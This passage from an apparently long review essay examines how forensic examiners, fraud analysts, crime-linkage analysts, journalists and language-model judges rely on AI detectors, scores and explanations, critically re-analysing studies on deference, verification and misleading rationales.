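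The proposed remedy, which the Dutch police are considering, is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. If the order carries no information, an examiner has no reason to spend less time on the ninth print than on the first. The second experiment shuffled the lists but did not test this remedy, because examiners still saw scores and had no reason to think the order was random. A fair test would hide the scores and tell examiners that the order is random.

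Shuffling also has a drawback, because in ordinary searches the true match is usually first if it is in the list at all, and examiners may look hardest there. Shuffling gives up that advantage to keep a convincing non-match from benefiting from first place. Dror and Wertheim considered it premature to recommend a best practice from their work alone. They first wanted to know whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

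### Fraud analysts who saw scores and reasons

The fingerprint experiments changed a rank or score but included no explanations. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave explanations to three professional fraud analysts reviewing card purchases from an online retailer. The analysts first judged purchases from details such as the addresses and the card's history. They then judged others with the detector's fraud score as well, and finally with a feature explanation of that score. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and green if they pushed it away.

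Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), with the same three analysts, purchases they had not seen, and conditions closer to those of their job. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter are standard methods of calculating how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction.

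| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 | Sent to a senior analyst, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 2.2% |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 2.6% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 2.8% |
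| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 3.2% |
| Details, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 | 1.6% |

In the first experiment, analysts worked faster with the score alone, but their accuracy seemed to fall to about that of a coin toss. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, though the evidence for this is thin. Jesus and colleagues accepted differences that chance would produce up to 10% of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The drop in accuracy met that standard (p = 0.08), but the recovery did not. The three stages also always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

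A bigger problem was that half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts review at work. Someone used to the lower rate will tend to approve purchases, and here that meant missing many frauds. The analysts caught only 36% of them without the score and 25% with it.

In the first experiment, the three methods also often gave different reasons for the same score. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their listed features. What an analyst learned about a purchase therefore depended heavily on the designers' choice of method.

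Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the 15% fraud rate and increased the number of purchases per display to 500. They let analysts send a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers also added two sham explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

This time the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82% (p = 0.03), the opposite of the earlier result. The explanations added no measurable improvement. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, since anyone who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost, which they call percent dollar regret. With the weights they chose, it is:

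regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × M) / (4 × G)

B is the value of genuine purchases that analysts blocked, M is the value of frauds they approved, and G is the value of all genuine purchases. A genuine purchase counts at four times its value because the customer is likely to spend another three times that amount in future. Blocking it costs 0.8 times its value, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future spending (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). A missed fraud costs three times its value, which allows for bank penalties and the further fraud it may attract. The weights come partly from sales data and partly from the analysts' own estimates.

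Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of equal price, 15 of them fraudulent, and wrongly blocks 10 and misses 8 frauds. The analyst's accuracy is 82% and the regret is (8 + 24) / 340, or 9.4%. Wrongly blocking only 5 would raise accuracy to 87% but lower regret only to 8.2%. Approving everything would give 85% accuracy and a regret of 13%.

The score had a similar effect in the experiment. Analysts blocked fewer genuine purchases but still caught only about half the frauds. Regret fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

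Analysts did ask for a further check less often when they had the score, sending 2.2% of purchases to a senior analyst, compared with 5.9% without it. These referrals are the closest either experiment comes to measuring verification, because the senior analyst may phone the customer or look for evidence elsewhere. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the decision time for each purchase referred. On that basis, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per decision came from less verification rather than from quicker reading.

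Fewer referrals may have been sensible, since the analysts were also more accurate. But the researchers assumed that the senior analyst would always be right, and they did not report how the analysts would have handled the same purchases without the score. The results therefore can't show how many useful checks the analysts gave up.

The explanations mainly affected how sure the analysts felt. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. But analysts who saw explanations took longer to decide and didn't send reliably fewer purchases to a senior colleague. Lay people showed a similar gap between feeling informed and deciding well, though their tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

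The sham explanations did not raise confidence, and analysts rated the information as much poorer when they saw them. This counts against the idea that explanations of any kind make a detector seem competent. But decisions were about as good with sham explanations as with real ones. The analysts could apparently recognise and ignore useless explanations, but they gained no measurable benefit from the real ones.

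The explanations may even have led analysts to miss more fraud. Analysts caught 38% to 41% of frauds with the real explanations, against 49% with the score alone. Each display had only about 75 frauds, so the difference is six to eight frauds and could be chance, but it is too large to rule out harm.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the explanations pointed to parts of the data worth examining. Another stopped using them when they made no sense. A third read them carefully and double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that at least some of this checking would not happen in live work. If so, the explanations might slow analysts less in live work than in the experiment, but analysts would also check them less.

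The analysts also asked for explanations that they could easily verify against other data, which is close to Fok and Weld's advice. Unlike the factory inspectors, who could compare a circuit board with a faultless one, fraud analysts have no such reference. If they learn that the delivery address raised the score, they still don't know whether the customer has just moved house.

Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were all the analysts available for this work. The purchases were also mostly ones on which the detector was unsure, because the retailer's software automatically approves 82% of purchases and rejects 3%, and analysts see most of the rest. A middling score gives analysts no clear verdict to follow or reject, so neither experiment measures how much they rely on right and wrong verdicts, or what they would do when the detector was confident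 but wrong.

### Averaging an examiner with a face algorithm

Another way to combine people and detectors is to have each answer without seeing the other's answer. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 forensic face examiners 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners had three months and could use their usual tools. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from sure that it showed the same person to sure that it showed different people.

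The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93, and the best of four algorithms had 0.96. When the researchers converted that algorithm's scores to the examiners' scale and averaged them with each examiner's ratings, the median AUC rose to 1.0, a perfect ranking. Averaging two examiners' ratings helped less, presumably because two examiners tend to share more mistakes than an examiner and an algorithm do.

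The examiners never saw the algorithm's scores, so the experiment did not test whether they would defer to them. It shows what a laboratory could gain by collecting both judgements independently and combining them with a formula. An examiner who saw the score first might shift towards it, as lay volunteers did, and some of the gain from independent errors would disappear.

The 2018 result is also dated, because the algorithm is from 2017 and face algorithms have improved greatly since. The gain depended on the examiner and the algorithm having similar ability. When the algorithm is much more accurate than the examiner, giving both equal weight can make the combined answer worse than the algorithm's own.

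Police searches are also harder than comparing a single pair of photographs. Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30% for professional face examiners in simulated searches that used better photographs than investigators usually have. Many agencies don't require the people who review search results to be trained in face recognition, so the examiners in the 2018 experiment were probably better than the person who checks a typical candidate list.

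### Training intelligence analysts to spot synthetic images

An analyst can catch a detector's mistakes only if they can judge some of the evidence without it. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether half an hour of training improves that ability. Without a detector, 32 US government intelligence analysts each judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, attended the training, and then judged 40 more, giving 2,544 usable judgements.

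The trainer showed them 50 synthetic images and seven real ones and pointed out faults such as impossible anatomy, waxy skin, objects that couldn't work and inconsistent shadows. The trainer also warned against relying on any single clue, because real photographs can contain odd details too, for instance from compression.

Before training, the analysts were correct about 70% of the time. This is one of the few tasks that allow a fair comparison between professionals and the public, because an earlier study had tested the public on the larger collection these images came from. The public recognised about 72% of real images and 76% of synthetic ones. The analysts did no better, so working in intelligence had not by itself made them good at telling real images from synthetic ones.

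Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real images. These figures appear to rest on the wrong comparison. Two groups of analysts saw two sets of images in opposite orders, and both groups had the training halfway through. The reported effect is the second group's gain in accuracy minus the first group's, which would be zero if the training helped both groups equally and the two sets were equally hard. It therefore mostly measures how much harder one set was than the other.

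Averaging the two groups' gains cancels the difference between the sets. The paper's regression results, which it rounds to whole percentage points, give these figures:

| Images | First group, before and after | Second group, before and after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% to 73% | 68% to 78% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% to 63% | 61% to 71% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% to 84% | 77% to 87% | 8 points |

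On this reading, the training still helped, but less than the paper claims and mainly on synthetic images. In a separate analysis that averages the two groups this way, the paper reports that analysts became better at telling real images from synthetic ones (p = 0.003). They may also have become slightly more inclined to call an image synthetic, though that shift could be chance. Every analyst had the training, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images.

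Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained about 9 points, those with less than a year 5 points, and those with more than a year 2 points. Each group had only about ten people, so the differences are uncertain. If they are real, the training mostly helped beginners catch up, since they had started about 11 points behind the others.

Written comments also became somewhat more specific. Before the training, analysts wrote comments such as "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, one pointed out that a chair seat was floating. Specific reasons are more useful in casework because a colleague can check them against the image and disagree.

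Getting better at spotting synthetic images may help an analyst who works with a detector more than getting better at recognizing real ones. The AI models in Tan and colleagues' study erred only by missing synthetic images, so an analyst who could spot some of those would catch what the models missed. However, that study's images showed damaged goods and receipts, while the training images showed people. The training also used image generators from 2024, and analysts who learn to look for a fault may become too trusting when newer generators stop producing it.

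Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts only immediately after the training and gave them unlimited time for each image. Another experiment would have to test whether the skill lasts for weeks, and whether it leads anyone to overrule a detector that labels a synthetic image as real with high confidence.

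## Analysts observed and interviewed at work

Experiments limit what analysts can look at. At work, analysts can leave the detector's screen to search another database or call a colleague, and the most direct way to learn whether they do is to watch them. However, observers seldom learn which verdicts were wrong, and they rarely have a second group doing the same job without the detector for comparison. In interviews, analysts may also describe how they mean to work rather than how they actually work.

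### A search for serial offenders

The Serious Crime Analysis Section, a unit of the UK's National Crime Agency, tries to work out which sexual offences against strangers were committed by the same person. Many offenders leave no physical evidence, so the unit's analysts rely on behaviour. An analyst studies one case, called the index offence, lists the actions that the offender might repeat, and searches a database of about 37,000 cases for them. A shared behaviour is good evidence of a link only if it is unusual, because unconnected offenders often do the same common things.

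Researchers worked with the agency to build a detector called LATIS. It ranks other offences by the probability, from 0 to 1, that the index offender also committed them. Beside each probability is a feature explanation made up of five coloured cells, for similarity of method, distance, time between the offences, difference in time of day and difference in the victims' ages. A stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the score. A button opens a separate grid, the behavioural matrix, with a row for each chosen offence and a column for each recorded behaviour, sometimes more than a hundred of them. The matrix doesn't use the model's predictions and resembles the grids analysts already made by hand.

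*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, July 2026) describes how six of the unit's analysts used the tool. All six were volunteers, and three were senior analysts. They worked at their own secure site on real series of offences that were new to them. Four analysts worked on three series each and two worked on two each, for a total of 16 sessions, which typically lasted 75 minutes to two hours. In each session, the analyst had one index offence and the top 20 candidates from LATIS. At least one candidate really was linked to the index offence, but neither the analysts nor the researchers running the sessions knew that.

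### What the analysts looked at

Eye tracking showed that analysts using LATIS looked most often at the candidates' case numbers, which they used to look up the cases in other sources. Woodhams and colleagues had hoped for this behaviour, and two researchers who sat in on the sessions also saw analysts move freely between LATIS and their usual databases. This is good evidence that the analysts sought information beyond the detector's output. But the eye tracker did not cover the other databases, so it could not record what analysts read there, and the study does not establish whether that reading changed their minds. Analysts may also have looked at a case number several times just because it was awkward to copy.

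Analysts looked most at the case numbers, then at distance and similarity of method. They stopped looking at the probabilities partway down the list but kept looking at distance and similarity of method in the lower rows. That is encouraging, given the concern that fingerprint analysts may skim the lower ranks of a candidate list. But a list of 20 that fits on one screen is easy to finish, and these analysts usually had more than an hour.

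Woodhams and colleagues also take the attention to these two features as a sign that the explanation suits the way analysts work. But the analysts may simply have been drawn to the strongest colours. The two features were among those that contributed most to the scores, so their cells would often have had these colours, and one analyst said that strong colours drew attention.

LATIS logged each opening of the behavioural matrix. Analysts opened it 279 times in all, and at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. Adding up each person's sessions reveals large differences:

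| Analyst | Sessions | Times opened | Total minutes open | Average minutes per opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63 | 44 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 61 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 73 | 227 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 47 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 56 | 200 | 3.6 |

Analysts 3 and 6 account for more than three-quarters of the time the matrix was open. Analyst 2 opened it often but for only about 19 seconds on average, long enough to check a few behaviours but hardly several dozen. Analyst 4 opened it four times in the first session, for 47 minutes in total, and then once in each later session, for 19 and 11 seconds. Perhaps this analyst had begun to trust the ranking, or preferred to check cases in another database. The log doesn't record the reason, or whether anyone was reading the matrix while it was open.

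Woodhams and colleagues report that the average time the matrix stayed open per opening fell from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They attribute this to a more complex first case and growing familiarity with the tool. But Analysts 5 and 6 missed the third session, and Analyst 6 tended to keep the matrix open for a long time. For the four analysts who completed all three sessions, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6. These four did not show a steady decline, which could have been an early sign of deference.

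In 260 of the 279 openings, analysts compared the index offence with a single candidate. That comparison can show that the two share a behaviour, but not how many other offenders do the same. To judge whether the behaviour is distinctive, analysts have to rely on experience or run another search.

### A faulty chart, and a missing comparison

LATIS also had a radar plot, which showed the five features of each chosen candidate on five spokes. Analysts pointed out during the study that the plot's data were wrong, and the researchers discarded their results for it. This is the study's clearest case of analysts catching a software error. They may have noticed that the plot didn't match the coloured cells, which displayed the same features, but Woodhams and colleagues don't say how many analysts noticed the error or how soon. A faulty chart is also probably easier to spot than a wrong candidate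 at the top of the list, which might look convincing in every display.

Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts use the AI's output to support their established methods rather than replace them. The case look-ups and matrix openings fit that conclusion. They are much weaker evidence that transparency caused the checking, because nobody used LATIS without the coloured cells. Analysts who had always built behavioural grids by hand might have opened the matrix just as often after seeing a ranking alone. They also knew they were being observed, with an eye tracker in front of them and two researchers taking notes.

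The study also cannot show whether checking helped. Every list contained at least one linked offence, so the researchers could have counted how often analysts found it, but they report only how analysts used and rated the tool. A stronger test would give analysts some lists with the coloured cells and some without, and put an unlinked offence first on a few of them. If analysts looked up fewer cases when they had the cells, the explanation would be replacing checks, as happened with the lay people who opened fewer documents once they had reasons.

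The matrix has limits as a safeguard too. An offence the model ranked 21st was not on the list, so analysts could not select it for comparison. The model also learned from recorded behaviour, so an error in those records might well appear in both the ranking and the matrix. An analyst would have to go back to the original case material to find it.

### Fingerprint analysts who can't see each other's answers

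With LATIS, each analyst decides how much to check. The Dutch national police give fingerprint analysts less choice, because two of them must separately examine any match a colleague proposes. While one analyst works on the mark, the software greys it out in the other's queue. Gibb and Riemen explain that in a more casual handover, an analyst who calls a mark an easy identification when passing it on gives away the answer, and a junior analyst may be afraid to contradict a senior one.

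The software also records what each analyst saw before and after the reference print appeared. The analyst first studies the mark alone and colours each feature green for high confidence, yellow for a feature whose exact type is unclear, or red for low confidence. The software locks these markings and then displays the print. If the print helps the analyst notice something more in the mark, the analyst must colour that feature blue. Gibb and Riemen call this circular reasoning, because the analyst uses the print to interpret the mark and then uses the mark to identify the print.

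A reviewer can use the blue features to see how much the candidate print affected an analyst's reading of the mark. An identification that depends on several blue features deserves more suspicion than one based only on green features. This influence would be hard to reconstruct from a LATIS search, where the analyst sees the ranking from the start.

Other rules keep the circumstances of the case separate from the examination. Analysts do not handle marks from their own region. They put more effort into marks with more value as evidence, so a mark in blood in the hallway outside a flat gets more attention than one on the inside of the flat's front door. If the two analysts disagree and the case goes to three more, each of the three works alone before they meet. One of them temporarily chairs the discussion but does not outrank the others. Eight people may have worked on the mark by then.

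The police often decide that this last step is unnecessary because other fingerprints have already identified the same person. That is sensible for the investigation, but nobody finds out which of the two analysts was right, even though a laboratory could learn a good deal from those disagreements.

The two analysts' checks are not fully blind, because a mark reaches them only after a colleague has picked out a candidate. Anyone who knows how the queues work can infer that somebody already thinks the prints match. The police could disguise this by adding known non-matches to the queue. Although the two analysts work independently of each other, they both rely on the detector, since they examine the candidate that its search turned up. If that print comes from a different finger but looks very similar, the resemblance could mislead them both.

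Gibb and Riemen present a well-reasoned workflow, but they do not test it by comparing error rates with and without blind examination. They say the Dutch police have seen error rates similar to those in a well-known American test, which found 0.1% false positives and 7.5% false negatives. It isn't clear whether the Dutch figures count individual mistakes or only those that remain after the whole process, and casework rarely reveals undisputed mistakes. Riemen also has an interest in how the system looks, because he manages it and sits on a users' board run by the fingerprint technology company IDEMIA.

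### Reasons, and one tool to find them in

Analysts ask for fairly consistent things. In focus groups held before LATIS was developed, crime-linkage analysts wanted automated help, but they also wanted to see how the tool reached its predictions and to make the final decision themselves. For *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems*, Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts in fields including journalism, security and finance. The experts' views differed by sector, but they shared a concern about "black-box" tools, which don't show how they reach their answers.

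Intelligence analysts have similar concerns. CSIRO's *Towards an All in One Media Forensics Tool* is the abstract of a talk by Matthew Wright, a computer scientist at Rochester Institute of Technology. It describes studies of what 30 US intelligence analysts, 24 US journalists and 11 Bangladeshi journalists need from deepfake detectors and their explanations. The researchers conclude that these groups need a single tool for all their media forensics. They propose organising its interface around an ontology, a structured map of a field's concepts and how they relate.

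Analysts in the LATIS evaluation paid some attention to all five features in the explanation. One liked having them side by side because the usual method required a separate search for each. Another wanted to remove features that were irrelevant to the case. These analysts seem to have valued the explanation partly as a quick way to find evidence, whether or not it also helped them understand how the model worked.

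They still gave mixed ratings for the tool's usefulness, and disagreed especially about whether it made them more productive. They rated it highest for being easy to use and learn. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the reasons improved decisions, because in experiments, how informed people feel often doesn't match how accurately they decide.

An all-in-one tool would make many checks quicker, and so make more of them worth the effort. An intelligence analyst could compare a video's sound, faces and individual frames without moving files between programs. But the crime-linkage analysts did some of their most useful checking outside their tool. Tests in one tool can also look like independent confirmations when they share a weakness, much as the four AI models in Tan and colleagues' study tended to miss the same synthetic photographs. An analyst who sees five green ticks on one screen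 may not think to ask who filmed the video. A good all-in-one tool would therefore need to give easy access to evidence from outside its own detectors.

### Journalists who turned to the detector late

Journalists also have to decide whether a recording is genuine, often with less time than a forensic laboratory. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a role-playing exercise, modelled on the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which 24 US journalists worked through invented breaking-news stories. They chose how to verify the videos and decided whether to publish. They could use DeFake, a detector the researchers made for journalists.

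The journalists began with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and sometimes turned to the detector when they were short of time or met another obstacle. They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political effect. But a few relied too much on the detector, especially when its verdict matched their first impression.

A drawback of working in this order is that journalists who consult a detector because they are short of time also lack the time to check its verdict. The verdict might then be their only evidence in the cases where they most need other evidence to compare it with.

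Over-reliance on matching verdicts also complicates the advice to judge before seeing the detector's answer. Someone who suspects that a video is fake may treat a "fake" verdict as confirmation and stop looking, although both could be wrong. Swofford and Champod's Level 2 would not catch this, because its formal procedure begins only when the analyst and the detector disagree. A laboratory could address this by also checking a random sample of the cases where they agree.

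A role-play falls somewhere between an interview and observation. The journalists made choices in response to events, but contacting a source in an invented story takes much less effort than reaching a real one, so they may have verified more than they would in a newsroom. Their over-reliance is harder to attribute to the role-play, since it appeared even though checking was easy.

Saniat Javid Sohrawardi, one of the researchers, wants developers to tell users about conditions that make a detector less accurate, such as poor lighting or heavy compression. Such warnings describe the detector in general, whereas a heat map concerns one verdict. A journalist can see that a warning applies to a dark, blocky video without understanding anything about the model. The researchers also urge caution about releasing deepfake detectors until journalists understand their limitations better.

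### Who can use the final say

The crime-linkage analysts got to make the final decision, as they had asked. That authority is much more useful to people with enough knowledge and time to disagree with the detector, and surveys suggest that many people who handle digital evidence have too little of either.

Hoppmann, Lassak and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Usability and Legal Practice*, surveyed 101 people who work in the justice system of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, including 46 prosecutors, 15 judges and seven digital forensics experts. Nearly all said that backlogs of digital evidence play a significant role in investigations and court proceedings, and 95% wanted more teaching on the subject for police investigators and lawyers.

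Only three of the 15 judges had attended any training related to digital forensics in the past five years. German judges particularly need such training because they direct the questioning in court and can order further investigation. A judge who doesn't know how a search might miss a file is unlikely to order another search.

Having digital forensics experts in the office may help prosecutors handle digital evidence. Prosecutors who had them rated their office's skills and handling of digital evidence much higher than other prosecutors rated theirs, but rated its resources about the same. The ratings are prosecutors' opinions of their own offices, and the offices with experts may specialise in cases where prosecutors learn more about digital evidence anyway.

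The seven experts in the survey were more skeptical of triage than the other respondents. Among the others, 77% agreed that general triage improves efficiency, and 85% agreed that technical triage, a quick preliminary analysis of the data, does so. Four of the experts disagreed in both cases, and three of them disagreed strongly about technical triage.

Seven people are too few to represent a profession, and the questions were about triage in general rather than AI. Still, the experts can better see what a quick search misses. People who only receive the results will notice that they arrived sooner but not that a message is missing. So a laboratory that judged an AI triage tool by the satisfaction of prosecutors and judges could easily overlook its worst errors.

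*Ctrl Alt Deceit Policing the Deepfake Dilemma* (2026) presents a survey of police and other digital forensics practitioners about their experiences, perceptions and technical understanding of deepfakes, to find gaps in current methods. Mac Dermott of Liverpool John Moores University has made the anonymised answers available to other researchers. A survey like this can show where practitioners feel unprepared, but they may not know how well they would do on a real item.

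Of the 32 intelligence analysts in the training experiment by Kamali and colleagues, about a third used generative AI rarely, a third occasionally and a third frequently. Despite this experience, the group was no better than the public at spotting synthetic images before the training. The usage figures offer a little non-vendor evidence of how often analysts use AI, though they cover generative AI and not detectors.

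A lack of time may be harder to fix than a lack of training. Hoppmann and colleagues cite DFPulse, a large international survey in which digital forensics experts reported heavy workloads, too few staff and significant backlogs. Most of the crime-linkage analysts had well over an hour to review a list of 20 candidates. If other index offences were waiting, they would have to drop some of their checks, and the easiest to drop would be looking up a case in another database.

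## Tests of whether the written reasons can be trusted

Analysts who have no time to look up a case in another database can still read the detector's reasons. This shortcut is useful only if good reasons usually accompany right verdicts. Researchers can test this without analysts by comparing verdicts with reasons on items whose true answers they know. These tests can reveal a convincing reason for a wrong verdict, but they cannot show whether an analyst would have believed it.

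### An agent that reviews a fraud detector's scores

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested a system with two stages. First, a classifier gives each payment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Then an agent, a language model that can call other software before it answers, reviews payments with middling scores, between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent runs on the model Llama 3.3 70B and can request four things:

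- the details of the payment
- the classifier's score and the five features that moved it most
- the connections between the accounts involved and other accounts
- how closely the payment resembles known fraudulent and legitimate payments

It then returns "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", which passes the case to a person, and writes a rationale.

The payments came from PaySim, a simulation of a mobile money service, so Sharma knew which were fraudulent. On 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate payments, the agent was right 39 times (65.0%). Calling a payment fraudulent whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right 43 times (71.7%). The agent never escalated a payment, and it was wrong about six of the eight payments on which it disagreed with the classifier.

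Case 3929213 was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70, larger than most of its type. The receiving account had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave the payment a score of 0.677, and the two features that moved the score most both pointed to fraud. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders "could suggest a suspicious pattern". But the payment was closer to the nearest legitimate example (a distance of 0.014) than to the nearest fraudulent one (0.072), and on that basis the agent returned "not fraud".

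An analyst who checked the facts in this rationale would have found them accurate, but the agent gave one of them too much weight. In all eight disagreements, the classifier's score was above 0.5, and the agent returned "not fraud" and cited a shorter distance to the legitimate examples. That comparison may be misleading. Legitimate payments vastly outnumber frauds in PaySim, and if the same was true of the examples, the nearest legitimate one would tend to be closer even when the payment was fraudulent.

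Eight disagreements are too few to establish that the agent is worse than the classifier. If the two were equally likely to be right in each disagreement, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The study is better evidence that a coherent rationale doesn't show that the agent has improved on the classifier's score, because the agent wrote coherent rationales both when it corrected errors and when it made them.

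The even mix of cases also affects how accurate the agent appears. It cleared six frauds that the classifier had caught and two legitimate payments that the classifier had wrongly flagged. In a similar group of 103,165 payments with middling scores, only 184 were fraudulent. If the agent cleared payments at the same rates there, it would clear about 37 frauds and nearly 6,900 legitimate payments. It would then be more accurate than the classifier while letting more fraud through. This estimate is very rough because it relies on two payments out of 30, and Sharma warns against treating the accuracy figures as a forecast of performance in use.

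### A rule for escalating disagreements

Because the agent never escalated a case, Sharma devised a rule for escalation. A case goes to a person if the agent requests it, or if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. Otherwise, the agent's verdict stands. The rule would have escalated two of the 60 payments, including case 3929213, and the agent was wrong about both.

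Sharma wrote the rule after inspecting the agent's mistakes on these 60 payments, then tested it on the same payments. A rule based on known mistakes will catch some of them, so only a test on new cases can show whether it works. Sharma acknowledges this and calls the rule exploratory.

The rule helped only a little, even on the payments that prompted it. Of the 58 payments the rule didn't escalate, the agent was right about 39 (67.2%) and the classifier about 41. The classifier also made 15 of the agent's 21 mistakes, so no rule based on disagreement between the two could have caught those.

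The agent was also unlikely to do much better than the classifier, because everything it could request came from the classifier's own data and model.

### Narratives about the wrong week

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives help a reader decide when to trust a prediction. The readers were language models, and the predictions were forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned each forecast and its feature explanation into a short narrative, then acted as judges, making 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

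In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the inputs, the feature explanation and the forecasting model's error rates. Accuracy was 39.2% when they also had a narrative, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Narratives did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the other experiments either.

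The second experiment added a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. Judges were right 45.0% of the time with no narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence whatever it contained.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The increases are small, and the placebo's narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The experiment found no reliable difference between the two narratives, but that does not prove they had the same effect. Judges who saw the real narratives were also 39.2% accurate in the first experiment and 47.9% accurate in the second, on what was apparently the same task. Still, the judges did not become less confident on seeing a narrative with figures for the wrong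 week, as careful readers should have, especially with the right figures alongside.

More worryingly, judges in another experiment caught fewer unreliable forecasts when they were given a narrative. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the records of past electricity use that the forecasting model used, making consumption look unusually low in cold weeks and unusually high in warm ones. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They identified 30% of the forecasts based on corrupted records as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one.

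These narratives were faithful to the forecasting model because they correctly described which inputs had moved the forecast, but they presented the corrupted figures as if they made sense. Similarly, if a clerical error had merged two customers' records, a fraud narrative could accurately cite payments from the merged record that the customer never made. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

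### A lower bar for accepting an answer

The narratives also slightly raised judges' accuracy on ordinary forecasts, from 95.0% to 98.3%. In both cases, the judges had become more likely to call a forecast reliable. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, from October 2026, reports a similar change and gives a way to measure it. In the main test, 14 multimodal models, which take both images and text, judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The researchers kept each answer the same and varied its accompanying explanation.

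They measured two rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. They then combined the two using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

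The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, d′, is higher when the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion, c, is lower when the judge accepts answers more readily.

| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
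|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The averages give a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46 with no explanation, and a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.84 with a plain justification. With the justification, the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they accepted answers more readily. The researchers calculated both measures separately for each judge and reached the same conclusion. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by about 13 points.

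The electricity study fits this pattern. If "unreliable" counts as a rejection, d′ is about 1.1 both with and without a narrative. The narratives therefore seem to have made the judges more accepting, with little effect on their ability to recognise a bad forecast.

The two studies seem to disagree about irrelevant text. In the October study, generic text made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation borrowed from another item made them much more likely to. But the October study measured acceptance, while the electricity study's placebo result concerned confidence. The borrowed text was also easier to recognise as misplaced in the October study. An explanation of disease in Tajikistan is plainly out of place below a question about national incomes, whereas a narrative about another week in the same house looks much like the right one.

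Another test is relevant to forensic displays that combine prose with a highlighted region. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers about objects in photographs when they saw no explanation, and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. They rejected 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, although the box showed where the object was and gave no evidence that the answer was right.

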